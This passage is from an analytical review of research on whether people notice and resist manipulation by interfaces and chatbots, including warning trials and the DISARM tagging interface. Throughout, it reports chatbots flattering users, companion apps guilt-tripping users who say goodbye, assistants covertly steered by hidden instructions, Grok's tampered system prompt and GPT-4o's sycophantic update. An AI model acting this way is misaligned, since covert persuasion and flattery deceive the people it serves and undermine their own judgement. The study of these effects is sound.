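Bongard-Blanchy and colleagues set a stricter test but gave people more help. They showed 406 British adults ten screens for 10 to 40 seconds each, after explaining that only some contained a design that might influence behaviour. Nine of the ten did. Participants had to describe the element and say what the company wanted from it, and 59 per cent correctly identified at least five of the nine.

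The researchers then explained each pattern and asked people how much they agreed that it would be likely to influence them, from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). The table shows six of the nine patterns.

| Design | Fully recognised it | Average rating of its likely influence |
|---|---|---|
| Hotel page saying that only two rooms are left | 84% | 0.39 |
| Button that shames people for declining | 71% | −0.85 |
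| One-sided explanation of face recognition | 53% | −0.03 |
| Next episode that plays automatically | 49% | 0.72 |
| Confusing page for closing an account | 16% | 0.36 |
| Single button for agreeing to several things | 14% | 0.36 |

Nearly everyone recognised the pressure on the hotel page, yet people rated it among the designs most likely to influence them. A traveller may know that the site wants to hurry her and still not know whether the room will be available tomorrow. The shaming button loses most of its influence once someone recognises it, because she can decline without giving anything up. People rated autoplay the most influential design, and it was also the only one they found acceptable on average. The participant whose remark gave the paper its title named video streaming and hotel booking as the places where being aware doesn't help.

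The title makes recognition sound less useful than the data suggest. People who recognised more patterns rated themselves slightly less likely to be influenced. Each extra pattern went with a fall of 0.58 points in their total rating, which could range from −18 to 18, so someone who recognised all nine would score about five points lower than someone who recognised none. But these ratings are people's predictions about themselves. Participants were more worried about the effect of manipulative designs on other people than on themselves, so at least some of them must have been too optimistic. People under 40 recognised more patterns than the oldest participants, and those without education beyond high school recognised fewer, but neither age nor education predicted how easily people thought they would be influenced.

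### Mild and aggressive pressure

In *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns*, Luguri and Strahilevitz (2021) measured what people did instead of what they expected to do. They offered participants a paid identity theft protection plan. According to *Dark Patterns*, a University of Chicago Law School article on this research, participants believed their own money was at stake, but the researchers charged nobody and told them so afterwards.

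Di Geronimo and colleagues report that 11 per cent of people accepted the plan when there was no dark pattern. In the mild version, people could click "Accept (recommended)" or go to "Other options", where they could eventually refuse, and 26 per cent accepted. In the aggressive version, anyone who declined had to read about identity theft and wait ten seconds before moving on, and 42 per cent accepted.

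The aggressive version annoyed people enough to provoke a backlash, but it also brought in about twice as many extra customers as the mild one. Users could hardly fail to notice the pressure, and some may have signed up just to make it stop. Most users seem to have let the mild version's pressure pass, and a company that cares about its reputation might still prefer that version because it caused much less resentment. The lack of resentment doesn't prove that people missed the trick, though. The word "recommended" was in plain view, and they may have seen it and not minded.

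Someone who accepts such a plan might have wanted it. In a later experiment, Strahilevitz, Matthew Kugler and others addressed this problem by giving some participants a goal. According to the University of Chicago Law School, more than 1,700 Americans signed up for a realistic imitation of a video-streaming service and made six choices about their privacy. The researchers told half of them to choose as they normally would and the other half to protect their privacy as much as possible. Some participants encountered dark patterns, such as repeated requests to reconsider, altered default settings or extra clicks to refuse.

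The dark patterns led people in both halves to give up more privacy. Those with the goal were trying to protect their privacy, so preference can't explain the effect on them. Nobody had told them which tricks to expect, however. The experiment therefore shows that intending to protect privacy is not enough, but it didn't test how much recognising each pattern would help.

### Manipulative replies in conversation

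A chatbot can put similar pressure on people through what it writes. Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *The Siren Song of LLMs*, extend the term "dark pattern" to manipulative or deceptive behaviour in dialogue, whether someone designed it or it emerged in training. They gave 34 participants 11 scenarios, each with two possible chatbot replies, only one of which contained a dark pattern.

Participants readily objected when a chatbot broke a strong social norm, for example by pretending to have authority or starting sexual role-play. They also noticed commercial motives, intrusive questions, overconfidence and agreement without good reasons. They were more likely to miss or excuse politeness, flattery and long-windedness, which are normal for chatbots. They were especially likely to do so when they were concentrating on a task, or when they relied on the AI and doubted their own judgement.

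The study had 34 participants, too few to give a reliable detection rate, and its design probably made recognition easier than it is in real life. Someone who sees a flattering reply next to a plain one can tell what the flattery adds, but an ordinary user sees only the flattering one. Anything participants missed would therefore probably be even harder to notice in everyday use.

Most participants resisted behaviour they thought deceptive, but a smaller group accepted or even preferred it when they found it comforting, convenient or entertaining.

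This matters most for companion apps, which offer comfort as a product. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), De Freitas and colleagues examined how these apps respond when a user says goodbye. They had GPT write the user's side of each conversation. After the companion had replied four times, the researchers sent a farewell picked at random from a prepared list, such as "I think I'll log off now", and recorded the reply. They collected 200 replies from each of six apps and identified six manipulative tactics. These included implying that leaving would hurt the companion, pressing the user with questions, and ignoring the goodbye.

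No real users took part in these conversations, so the 1,200 replies show what the apps write, but not whether people see it as manipulative. Pressure after a goodbye should be fairly easy to recognise, since the user knows what she has just said and can tell when a reply ignores it. A reply that sounds hurt is more ambiguous. She might take it as a sign of affection, or she might see it as a guilt trip and still feel rude leaving, just as Janice understood what her father was doing and still cancelled her trip to New York.

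### Flagging a chatbot's tricks as they happen

In *AI Watchdog*, Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2026) tested whether people recognise dark patterns during live conversations. They recruited 150 Americans to use a chatbot based on GPT-4o, first to plan a week in Paris and then to research a work presentation about social media. The chatbot gave each person 28 replies, and the researchers instructed it to include a dark pattern in ten of them, at fixed points. Participants made a decision after each of these ten replies, and they could flag any message they thought contained a dark pattern.

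The hotel recommendation was much like the slanted bookshop. The chatbot described one hotel warmly in two or three sentences and the other in one plain sentence. Both hotels were real. The favoured one cost more and had lower ratings, which participants could check through a link.

Of the 150 participants, 120 flagged no dark patterns. The table shows how often people flagged each kind and how often they followed the suggestion that came with it. The flagging rate for brand bias is calculated from the overall average.

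| Dark pattern | Example | Flagged | Followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Complimenting the user's taste before making a suggestion | 4% | 77% |
| Claiming human experience | Remembering the smell of the bread | 14% | 73% |
| Brand bias | Praising one hotel and barely describing the other | about 7% | 29% |
| Sneaking | Bringing in a new topic as if the user had asked about it | 2% | 68% |
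| Harmful advice | Encouraging overindulgence in rich food | 2% | 60% |

The patterns were detectable. The two lead researchers read a random sample of 150 replies without knowing which ones were scripted to contain a pattern. Each found a pattern in 45 of the 51 scripted replies and in only 2 of the 99 neutral ones. But they had designed the experiment and had a list of definitions, while the participants were occupied with planning a holiday. Some participants may also have noticed an empty compliment and not thought it worth flagging, so the number of flags is a minimum for how many patterns they noticed.

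The experiment's main purpose was to test a separate program that helps users. Its animated dog monitored the conversation and barked when it detected a dark pattern, naming the type it suspected and asking the user to think again. The researchers randomly divided participants into five groups of 30.

| Group | Dark patterns flagged | Suggestions followed |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 3.7% | 71.7% |
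| Briefing about dark patterns beforehand | 10.0% | 60.0% |
| Briefing, plus writing an example | 10.7% | 59.3% |
| Warnings during the chat that users could dismiss | 4.3% | 53.7% |
| Warnings that users had to answer in writing | 0.7% | 63.0% |

After correction for multiple comparisons, only the dismissable warnings significantly reduced how often people followed the suggestions. Half of those without help chose the worse hotel, compared with 13 per cent of those who got these warnings. The groups did not differ significantly in flagging (p = 0.059) or in their later ratings of how present dark patterns had been.

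Poonsiriwong and colleagues conclude that recognising a dark pattern may be separate from resisting it, since the dismissable warnings changed what people did without leading them to flag more messages. But people have little reason to flag a message themselves when the warning dog has just barked at it. The ratings at the end are better evidence. On a seven-point scale, people who got these warnings gave an average of 3.1, and people without help gave 3.5. Allowing for the small groups, the warnings are unlikely to have raised the average by more than about 0.3 points. People may still have recognised particular tricks when the dog pointed them out, but later not thought of the conversation as full of them.

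The warnings may also have made people more cautious in general. Each person in this group received about 13 warnings, and roughly a third of those concerned replies that had no scripted dark pattern. Someone interrupted that often might start declining suggestions of every kind. In the hotel choice, at least, caution led people to the better option.

The figures for each type of pattern are weaker evidence that recognition doesn't help. Poonsiriwong and colleagues point out that people flagged claims of human experience most often, yet still followed the suggestion 73 per cent of the time. But 86 per cent of these claims went unflagged, so the overall figure could still have been 73 per cent even if everyone who flagged one had refused the suggestion. It is also unclear how much the patterns themselves influenced people, because no group received the same suggestions without them. People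 may have followed a suggestion that came after a compliment just because the suggestion was good.

People who were better at telling real news from misinformation flagged slightly more patterns (r = 0.19), but were not significantly less likely to follow the suggestions (r = −0.07). Both correlations are weak, and a sample of 150 can't rule out a small benefit. The experiment is a good reason to measure recognition and resistance separately, but it doesn't show that people who recognise a trick are no better at resisting it.

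Live flags could help settle this because each one is tied to a particular message, whereas a questionnaire at the end gives one overall impression of 28 replies. Researchers can tell whether a participant objected to the hotel's description before choosing it or only afterwards, and compare her choices after messages she flagged with her choices after messages she didn't. They could also count how often she flagged neutral replies. With ten scripted patterns and 18 neutral replies per person, they could then roughly estimate d′ for each participant instead of only for the whole sample. Poonsiriwong and colleagues report flags only for the scripted patterns, so readers can't tell how many flags were false alarms.

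### When there is nothing fixed to point at

A person who notices a dark pattern on a website can alert others, who can visit the same page and check it. Since 2010, an online "Hall of Shame" has collected examples that people post on social media. Software can also look for known dark patterns. CSIRO's *Deceptive patterns* reports that, in a sample of mobile screens, users found around 165 dark patterns without help and 453 with a detection tool.

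A screenshot of a chat is much less informative. If the bookshop customer posted the warm paragraph about a family saga, it would look like good advice for someone who likes family sagas. To see the slant, readers would need to compare it with the four flat descriptions, and perhaps also with what the chatbot tells other customers about the same books. Another customer who tried to check would mention different tastes and get a different answer.

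Even in the scripted chats in *AI Watchdog*, it was not always clear which replies contained a dark pattern. The researchers chose which replies should contain one, but GPT-4o worded them differently for each participant, and the two researchers who checked the sample agreed on the presence of a pattern in only 40 of the 51 scripted replies. Without a script, they would have had no list of replies to check. At the end of their experiment, Di Geronimo and colleagues could show people the insurance in the shopping basket and ask whether that was what they had spotted. To do the same for a slanted answer, researchers would have to show each person the neutral answer they would otherwise have received, which the chatbot never wrote.

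## Whether warnings, labels and debriefing reduce the influence

If noticing a chatbot's influence protects people from it, telling them about it should make their beliefs shift less. Trials of warnings are a good way to test this because researchers can randomly assign who gets a warning, but not who notices a slant.

### What to expect if awareness protects

A warning works only if it makes people more aware of the influence and that awareness helps them resist it. If beliefs shift as much with a warning as without one, people may have skipped the warning, or they may have understood it but it didn't help them resist.

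Small effects are also easy to misread. Suppose, in an invented experiment, that a chatbot with a hidden aim shifts beliefs by 10 points without a warning and by 8 points with one. The warning looks feeble. But if it raised the share of people who were aware of the attempt from 20 to 60 per cent, only 40 people in every 100 learned anything from it, and the whole reduction must have come from them:

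effect on each newly aware person = fall in the average shift ÷ rise in the share who are aware = 2 ÷ 0.4 = 5 points.

So awareness may have halved the influence on these people. The calculation assumes that the warning works only by making people aware of the attempt to influence them, which may be wrong. Someone who has just read that chatbots manipulate people might deny that she changed her mind, for fear of seeming gullible, or might start to distrust everything a chatbot writes.

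### Warnings about motives

In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison asked 2,144 Americans about six economic beliefs that most academic economists reject, such as that rent control improves the amount and quality of affordable housing. GPT-4.1 then argued for three rounds against a belief the participant held, with instructions to be persuasive but truthful.

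Before the conversation, a quarter of the participants saw no warning. Another quarter read an even-handed warning that AI systems can be biased and are not definitive sources on contested questions. The other half read that ChatGPT's training data favoured the party they opposed, so Republicans read about left-leaning sources and Democrats about right-leaning ones. Half of this group saw a stronger version that added facts about the politics of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and a photograph of him with a politician from the party they opposed.

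Without a warning, agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. It fell by 0.93 points after the milder partisan warning and by 0.86 after the stronger one, so the warnings reduced persuasion by 23 and 28 per cent respectively. Among people who had held the belief strongly, the stronger warning cut the share who abandoned it completely from 34 to 22 per cent.

The true percentage reductions may be somewhat larger. The researchers chose participants who already held these beliefs, so some of the change was probably regression to the mean. If 0.3 points of the change would have happened without any argument, the chatbot caused only 0.9 points of it. The stronger warning would have removed 0.34 of those 0.9 points, or 38 per cent, which still leaves most of the persuasion.

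In the transcripts from this experiment, people who had read the stronger warning wrote more and argued more, and DiGiuseppe and Robison found little sign that they had become more dismissive. Wardle, Brown and Scales (2026), in *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM-Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation*, suggest instead that people may resist an AI they think politically biased before they consider any of its arguments.

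In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) tested a warning that doesn't mention political parties. It explains that people can "prompt" a model to persuade or manipulate, and that the model may emphasise one side of an issue. Across two experiments, 3,208 Americans talked to a chatbot instructed to change their views. In one, GPT-4.1 discussed housing policy. In the other, Grok 4.5 discussed one of 15 subjects, such as the death penalty or the minimum wage.

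The warnings reduced the change in people's views by 48 per cent (confidence interval 37 to 59 per cent), but this figure depends on the method of calculation. On a 100-point scale, views changed by an average of 8.4 points without a warning, and the warnings reduced this by an average of 2.1 points, or about a quarter. The two methods weight the topics differently, and the 8.4-point average is very uncertain. The chatbot also usually argued against people's starting positions, so regression to the mean probably contributed too.

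In the Grok experiment, some participants also learned exactly which position the chatbot was instructed to promote. This specific warning reduced the change by 3.5 points, barely more than the general warning's 3.2, although a moderate difference between them could easily have gone undetected with 1,216 participants.

Some participants may have understated how much their views had changed to look independent. The housing experiment offers a partial check, because participants chose which of two organisations should receive 100 dollars. That choice had a real consequence, but it was only one of five equally weighted measures in the overall score.

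### Warnings about mistakes

Many AI products carry a warning that the system can be wrong, but not one about anyone's motives. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, tested such error warnings with an imaginary medical task instead of a chatbot. Participants decided whether a patient had a disease by judging whether a picture of tissue had more dark or light cells. A simulated AI recommended an answer for each of 60 pictures. Its answers were correct for 50 pictures and wrong for the other ten, which all had the same mix of cells. Participants then classified more pictures without the AI, which showed whether they had picked up its bias.

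The table gives the share of wrong answers on the kind of picture the AI got wrong. Figures for the second experiment are approximate.

| Experiment and warning | AI on: no warning | AI on: warning | AI off: no warning | AI off: warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: "20% of the recommendations made by the AI are wrong" | 29% | 13% | 19% | 7% |
| 1: the same, but "80% … are correct" | 29% | 20% | 19% | 13% |
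| 2: AI can be biased and make mistakes | 30% | 17% | 28% | 14% |
| 3: same warning as in 2 | 35% | 32% | 24% | 15% |

Vicente and Matute advise developers to emphasise a system's error rate instead of its accuracy. Their first experiment only weakly supports this advice, because the group that read "20% wrong" did not differ significantly from the group that read "80% correct".

The third experiment repeated the second one's warning, but the warning had almost no benefit while the AI was on. People who had advice and a warning got 32 per cent of these pictures wrong, compared with 4 per cent for people who worked without advice. Once the AI was off, the warned group did about as well as people who had never used it, but its advantage over the unwarned group was not statistically significant.

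In the first experiment, people who had no warning estimated that 22 per cent of the AI's recommendations were wrong. The true figure was 17 per cent, and both warned groups' estimates were further off. Yet the people without a warning followed the wrong recommendations most often. Knowing how often a system makes mistakes does little to help people who cannot tell, or do not check, which answers are wrong.

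### Exposing the tactics during the chat

Smith and colleagues' *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* describes an interface called DISARM, which is designed to mark the replies that users should doubt. They had 488 Americans ask a chatbot based on Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite for advice on one of eight topics. The chatbot had a harmful hidden aim, such as pushing someone who wanted help with money towards risky decisions.

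About half of the participants used an ordinary chat window. The others used DISARM, which interrupted them after the chatbot's third reply to warn that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, any reply that used a manipulative tactic carried a small tag identifying the pressure as emotional, cognitive or social. Clicking on the reply highlighted the relevant phrase and showed the name of the tactic, how it might be influencing the user, and the hidden motive it might serve. A summary modelled on a nutrition label counted the tactics used so far.

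Beliefs moved 15.3 points towards the chatbot's aim in the ordinary window and 3.3 points with DISARM, a reduction of 78 per cent. Some upward movement was likely in any case, because the software had steered people towards topics on which their first ratings were low. The remaining 3.3 points may therefore not be due to persuasion, but the experiment did not include a neutral chatbot to test this. People's confidence in their beliefs rose by about 11 points with or without DISARM.

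The experiment provides little evidence about whether people recognised the hidden aim. The researchers asked all participants what they thought the chatbot was trying to achieve, but the paper does not report the answers. The conversations give some indication for DISARM users, who had already read about possible motives. They offered no resistance in about 40 per cent of their messages, disputed the content of the advice in 28 per cent, and challenged the chatbot's motives in under 5 per cent. One user who challenged its motives wrote, "it feels like you are steering me to only that option".

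After these questions, the researchers revealed the hidden aim to everyone and asked them to rate the advice again on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Statement about the advice | Ordinary chat: before → after the reveal | DISARM: before → after the reveal |
|---|---|---|
| It was accurate | 4.91 → 3.93 | 3.76 → 3.15 |
| It considered several perspectives | 4.54 → 3.66 | 3.20 → 2.73 |
| It pushed me towards one conclusion | 4.30 → 5.28 | 5.55 → 5.85 |
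| It could help with my situation | 4.74 → 4.09 | 3.70 → 3.29 |
| I plan to act on some of it | 4.24 → 3.63 | 3.23 → 2.81 |

Learning the aim afterwards made people more critical, but not as critical as those who had seen the tags during the conversation. Even after the reveal, people in the ordinary chat rated the advice as less biased, and were more willing to act on it, than DISARM users had been before the reveal. One possible reason is that DISARM users had seen which phrases were meant to sway them, while the others had to reconsider a whole conversation from memory.

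The researchers did not ask about the original belief again, so despite the lower ratings of the advice, nobody knows whether the reveal undid any of the 15-point shift.

### Why some warnings do better than others

The 78 per cent reduction with DISARM is much larger than the reductions in the political experiments. The experiments used different chatbots and topics, so this doesn't show that tags are three times as effective as a paragraph of text. DISARM also combined an interruption, tags, explanations and a summary, and Smith and colleagues can't tell which of them mattered.

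Comparisons within a single experiment are safer than comparisons across experiments. In the study of economic beliefs, the partisan warnings reduced persuasion significantly more than the even-handed caution. Naming an opponent seems to have more effect than reminding people that AI is imperfect. In the Grok experiment, however, the general warning already mentioned manipulation, and telling people which side the chatbot was on added little. A plausible explanation is that people need a reason to suspect a motive, and further detail matters less.

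Knowing a chatbot's motive doesn't always reduce its influence, though. Customers in the bookshop experiment knew that the chatbot was promoting the labelled books, and the labels had no clear effect on what they chose. Perhaps suspicion helps more when people can come up with an alternative to what they're told. Someone who distrusts the source of an argument about rent control can usually think of a reply, but a customer who distrusts a chatbot's description of an unfamiliar novel has no description of her own to replace it. This can't fully explain the difference, because participants in the medical task could see the right answer for themselves and still followed bad advice.

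The timing of a warning may also matter, but no trial has given the same warning to some people before a conversation and to others during it. DISARM and the warnings that users could dismiss in *AI Watchdog* appeared during the conversation, next to the replies they concerned, and both reduced the influence. The warnings in the two political studies came before the conversation and also worked to some extent. In the study of biased autocomplete, warnings failed both before and after the task, perhaps because people find it harder to doubt what they have written than what they have read.

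### Better judgement or less trust

A warning could reduce a chatbot's influence by helping people tell good arguments from bad ones, or by making them discount everything it writes. The two effects would look the same in an experiment where the chatbot always misleads.

The proper test would have one group talk to a misleading chatbot and another to an accurate one, and would warn a random half of each group. Suppose that without a warning each chatbot shifts beliefs by 10 points. If the warning cuts both shifts to 5 points, it has only lowered trust. If it cuts the misleading chatbot's shift to 4 points and the accurate chatbot's to 9, it has improved people's *discrimination*, their ability to accept sound influence while resisting misleading influence.

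Whether a warning reduces misleading shifts more than accurate ones matters most when misleading conversations are rare. Suppose 10 conversations in 100 are misleading, the other 90 are accurate, and each shifts the user's belief by 10 points. A warning that halves every shift prevents 10 × 5 = 50 points of misleading shift but loses 90 × 5 = 450 points of accurate shift. To break even, it would have to reduce each misleading shift by nine times as many points as each accurate one. This calculation weights every point equally, but one ruinous piece of financial advice could easily outweigh many small corrections about rent control.

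None of these trials was a full test. DiGiuseppe and Robison used only a chatbot instructed to be truthful, so their warnings weakened the correction of mistaken beliefs. The stronger warning also slightly reduced trust in AI chatbots generally (by 0.10 SD) and made people less willing to let an AI challenge their opinions again (by 0.20 SD).

Those warnings were also slanted. Republicans read that Altman had donated to Joe Biden's re-election, and Democrats read that he had given a million dollars to Donald Trump's inaugural fund. Each group got true facts, selected to suggest opposite biases in the same chatbot. A reader who believed the warning had a sensible reason to discount what the chatbot said, but doing so led her to keep more of a mistaken belief. A politician could use the same method to keep supporters from accepting accurate information.

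Orchinik and Rand report a more hopeful result. Their warnings lowered general trust in AI by only 0.8 points on a 100-point scale, and the confidence interval (from a fall of 2.4 to a rise of 0.7) rules out a large loss. But a question about trust in AI generally doesn't measure whether a warned person would accept an accurate correction from the chatbot she is using. They acknowledge that this still needs testing.

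DISARM's effect on trust extended to AI assistants in general. Belief that AI assistants have their users' best interests in mind fell from 4.61 to 4.18 among people who used DISARM and hardly changed among the others, although everyone had learned about the manipulation by then.

DISARM also tagged manipulative replies, so users did not have to distinguish them from honest ones themselves. The tags were dependable because they came from the tactic the chatbot chose before writing each reply. A company monitoring someone else's chatbot would have only the text. Two of the researchers labelled 100 replies by hand and agreed only moderately with each other, and an AI classifier agreed with them barely more often than chance. Such a classifier would often tag honest replies by mistake. Vicente and Matute cite a study by Gaba and colleagues that shows the danger, in which a warning about bias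 made people less likely to trust a model that was in fact fair.

Their own medical task comes closest to the proper test, since the same AI gave both right and wrong advice. In the second experiment, warned participants followed fewer wrong recommendations than unwarned participants and made no more mistakes on the other pictures. This suggests they could tell right advice from wrong, but people could do the task almost perfectly alone, so a participant who ignored the AI would have scored about the same.

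### Persuasion in plain sight

A chatbot can be very persuasive without disguising what it is arguing for. The largest body of evidence comes from *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025). Its three experiments had 76,977 participants in Britain, counting repeat participants each time they took part. Nineteen models argued for positions on 707 political issues, in conversations that averaged nine minutes.

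In the average condition, participants' views moved by 9.4 points on a 100-point scale, compared with a randomly assigned group that had no persuasive conversation. A March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved views by 11.8 points. Researchers contacted some participants again a month after their conversations with GPT-4o and found that between 36 and 42 per cent of the original effect remained. These models are now old, so the results are little evidence of how far current models could move views.

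All participants in this study could see the chatbot's arguments, but they may not have been told beforehand that it would try to persuade them. They learned from the consent form that they might talk to an AI model, and they were debriefed at the end. The description of the procedure doesn't mention telling them the chatbot's aim in advance. Many could have guessed it, though, because they rated their agreement with a political statement before and after talking to a chatbot that argued for one side of the issue.

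Models instructed to supply facts and evidence, a technique users can see, moved people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Tailoring arguments to the individual, which users would find much harder to notice, added less than half a point.

A large belief shift under these conditions doesn't show that the chatbot manipulated anyone. People who learn relevant facts should sometimes change their minds, whether or not they know the speaker wanted them to. A shift that persists despite a warning also doesn't prove that people were unable to resist, since some may have checked the arguments and found them good.

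Judging such a case requires knowing more about the arguments and how the chatbot came to use them. When told to use information, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, and 62 per cent of them were accurate, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions. In some conditions, Hackenburg and colleagues also had software generate at least a dozen possible replies at each turn and send the one it predicted would change the person's mind most. On Klenk's account, this could count as manipulation even if the user knew about it, because the software selects replies for their effect and not for whether they give her a good reason. Tarsney would ask whether the claims left her closer to the view she would reach with full information. The same 12-point shift could result from true claims or false ones.

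## What happens outside the laboratory

In most experiments so far, researchers paid people to discuss a chosen subject with a chatbot for a few minutes. In everyday use, a chatbot with a hidden aim can pursue it only when the relevant subject comes up, and users have weeks to notice a pattern. Velez and colleagues studied these conditions with their own assistant, which people used for everyday tasks much as they would use ChatGPT.

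### Eight weeks with a covert persuader

The researchers emailed registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. After four weeks to get used to the assistant, 3,160 people entered the main experiment. For the next eight weeks, 1,422 of them used a version with secret instructions to argue against their view of universal basic income. This version was supposed to raise the subject at most once per conversation, in a sentence or two, and only where it fitted naturally. Everyone else used the same assistant without these instructions. At the end, a random subset of this second group had one conversation with a chatbot that argued directly against their view. All the other participants chatted about autumn.

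The covert assistant had few chances to bring up basic income, and after five weeks it had done so with only a third of its users. The researchers then added an economics story to everyone's daily news digest and suggested economic topics on the home page, which raised the share to 60 per cent.

| Measure | Eight weeks of covert persuasion | One overt conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Belief shift | 0.034 SD | 0.36 SD |
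| Higher rating for "trying to persuade me" | 0.128 SD | 1.55 SD |
| Higher rating for "felt biased" | 0.120 SD | 1.28 SD |
| Words about basic income in a typical persuasive conversation | 54 | 212 |

In the first three rows, the comparison group used the same assistant, or the same survey chatbot, without the persuasion. The covert belief shift was 0.05 points on a five-point scale, with a confidence interval from almost exactly zero to 0.069 SD. Velez and colleagues also treated support for a $1,500 monthly payment as a vote. On that measure, the overt conversation moved 21 people out of 100, while the covert assistant moved about one, which could be due to chance.

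The lack of openings explains only part of this. A couple of sentences in an answer about something else are evidently also a weak way to argue. The secret instructions raised the share of people who met at least one argument against their view by 51 percentage points. If the instructions affected only those people, their views shifted by about 0.034 ÷ 0.51 = 0.067 SD, less than a fifth of the shift from the overt conversation. People whose earlier conversations had offered more openings met more than twice as many of these arguments as people with few openings, but their views shifted no further.

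### Suspicion in the group and in the individual

Users of the covert assistant were slightly more likely to think it was biased or trying to persuade them. On average, they rated it 0.13 points higher on a five-point scale for trying to persuade them. A difference of that size could arise if 13 in every 100 users gave a rating one point higher and the other 87 didn't change their answers.

A gap this small is almost no guide to any one person's impression. If people's impressions follow the bell curves of signal detection theory, a randomly chosen user of the covert assistant would perceive more intent to persuade than a randomly chosen user of the ordinary one about 54 per cent of the time. For the overt conversation, the figure is 86 per cent. The small gap is detectable only because about 2,000 people answered.

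Velez and colleagues did not ask participants to identify the assistant's aim. Few could probably have done so, since the subject never came up for 40 per cent of them, and on average it came up in only about two of a person's 65 or so conversations. Someone can agree that an assistant "felt biased" because it once strayed into economic policy, without knowing which view it was promoting. If only the people who encountered an argument became more suspicious, the difference among them was still small, at about 0.25 SD.

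The participants also had clues that ordinary users would lack. The consent form mentioned that they might encounter persuasive information, and the weekly surveys included questions about their views on basic income and other policies. Someone who repeatedly answered the question about basic income and then heard about it from the assistant could have connected the two.

Suspicion seems to have made users slightly less willing to recommend the assistant or keep using it. Both measures were 0.113 SD lower among users of the covert version, but these users trusted the assistant about as much as others did and sent about as many messages. All participants earned four dollars for each week in which they had at least ten conversations, so the experiment can't show whether suspicious users would have left without the payment.

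### What a weak effect leaves open

The covert assistant hardly changed anyone's mind, so this experiment can't show whether people would notice covert influence that was more persuasive. Velez and colleagues argue that a company wanting a larger effect would have to raise its subject more often or argue harder, and that both would be easier to detect. Their figures are consistent with this. The overt conversation was about ten times as persuasive as the covert assistant and aroused about twelve times as much suspicion, so the covert assistant seems to have been only slightly more persuasive per unit of suspicion. But the estimate of the covert shift is so uncertain that the true ratio could be quite different. The overt chatbot also made no effort to hide its influence, and it began arguing just after a survey had asked about the same policy.

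The researchers' earlier pilot on the same platform comes closer to strong covert influence. They paid people to discuss social media with the assistant. For a random half, the assistant had secret instructions to argue that social media is good for mental health and not to volunteer any harms; for the rest, it gave a balanced account. The secret instructions made people less inclined to agree that heavy use harms the young, or that scientists consider social media harmful. The shift was 0.17 SD, five times the effect in the main experiment, and 0.10 SD remained three weeks later. By nine weeks it had shrunk to 0.03 SD, which could be chance. Velez and colleagues report no ratings of bias from the pilot, although these would be better evidence about strong covert influence than the main experiment's ratings.

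The pilot also suggests that a hidden aim would work best when users raise the relevant subject themselves. A chatbot that has to steer a conversation about recipes towards economic policy will seldom get far, but one that is asked about economic policy only has to slant its answer. Politics, policy and social issues come up in only about 6 per cent of American conversations with Claude, according to Anthropic figures that Velez and colleagues cite, so a chatbot with a political aim would get few such chances. The bookshop's customers would not have this protection, because every customer in a shop raises the subject that the seller cares about.

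### Grok and the baseball question

In May 2025, a hidden instruction in a widely used chatbot came to light within hours. Grok, which Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) describes one such question, from a baseball podcast that had asked for a player's statistics. xAI later said that at about 3.15 that morning somebody had changed Grok's system prompt (the standing instructions a chatbot receives before each conversation) to direct it to give a specific response on a political topic. The company said the change had bypassed its review process, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025).

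Ordinary users noticed because they could tell, without knowing anything about South Africa, that it didn't belong in an answer about baseball. Grok's replies on X were also public, so people could see that others were getting the same thing. If the instruction had told Grok to slant its answers only when people asked about South Africa, the topic would not have seemed out of place, and comparing replies would have revealed less. Velez and colleagues gave their assistant roughly that kind of instruction, and its users became only slightly more suspicious.

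### The flattering update to ChatGPT

A few weeks earlier, OpenAI had released an update that made GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, much more sycophantic. VentureBeat (2025) reported widespread complaints from users that it praised almost any idea, including delusional and destructive ones. The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong, and on Monday it began to restore the previous version.

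OpenAI had missed warning signs before the release. Its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that a small number of users had tried the update in advance and seemed to like it. Some expert testers said it felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy in its release process and sided with the users. OpenAI also thinks the training was partly to blame, because the update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a new signal of answer quality. Laboratory participants also tend to see flattering chatbots as unbiased, so users' approval was a poor test for sycophancy.

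Users could approve of the update in a trial and then expose it within days because an approval score averages over everyone, whereas exposure takes only a vocal minority. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time. If one in 10,000 had complained, there would have been 50,000 complaints, even if everyone else was delighted. The speed of the change probably helped too, because people could compare the new ChatGPT with the one they had used the week before. They would not have noticed such a contrast if the same flattery had been introduced over a year.

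### Undisclosed AI on a debating forum

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers from the University of Zurich posted comments written by language models on Reddit's r/changemyview without disclosing this, and they reported that nobody complained about the accounts. Users of the forum post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and award a "delta" to any comment that changes their mind. The moderators' later announcement, archived as AI Incident Database's *META* (2025), gives examples of the invented identities, including a rape victim and a trauma counsellor. For some comments, another model had first guessed the original poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics from earlier posts.

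The researchers' draft, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), reports that 18 per cent of these personalised comments earned a delta, compared with 17 per cent of comments that used only the post, 9 per cent of those that imitated the forum's style and 3 per cent of comments by people. The comparison with people is rough because the team left out deleted posts, which reduced the sample from 1,061 posts to 478, and did not randomly assign posts to human or AI commenters. Each AI comment was also selected as the best of 16 drafts.

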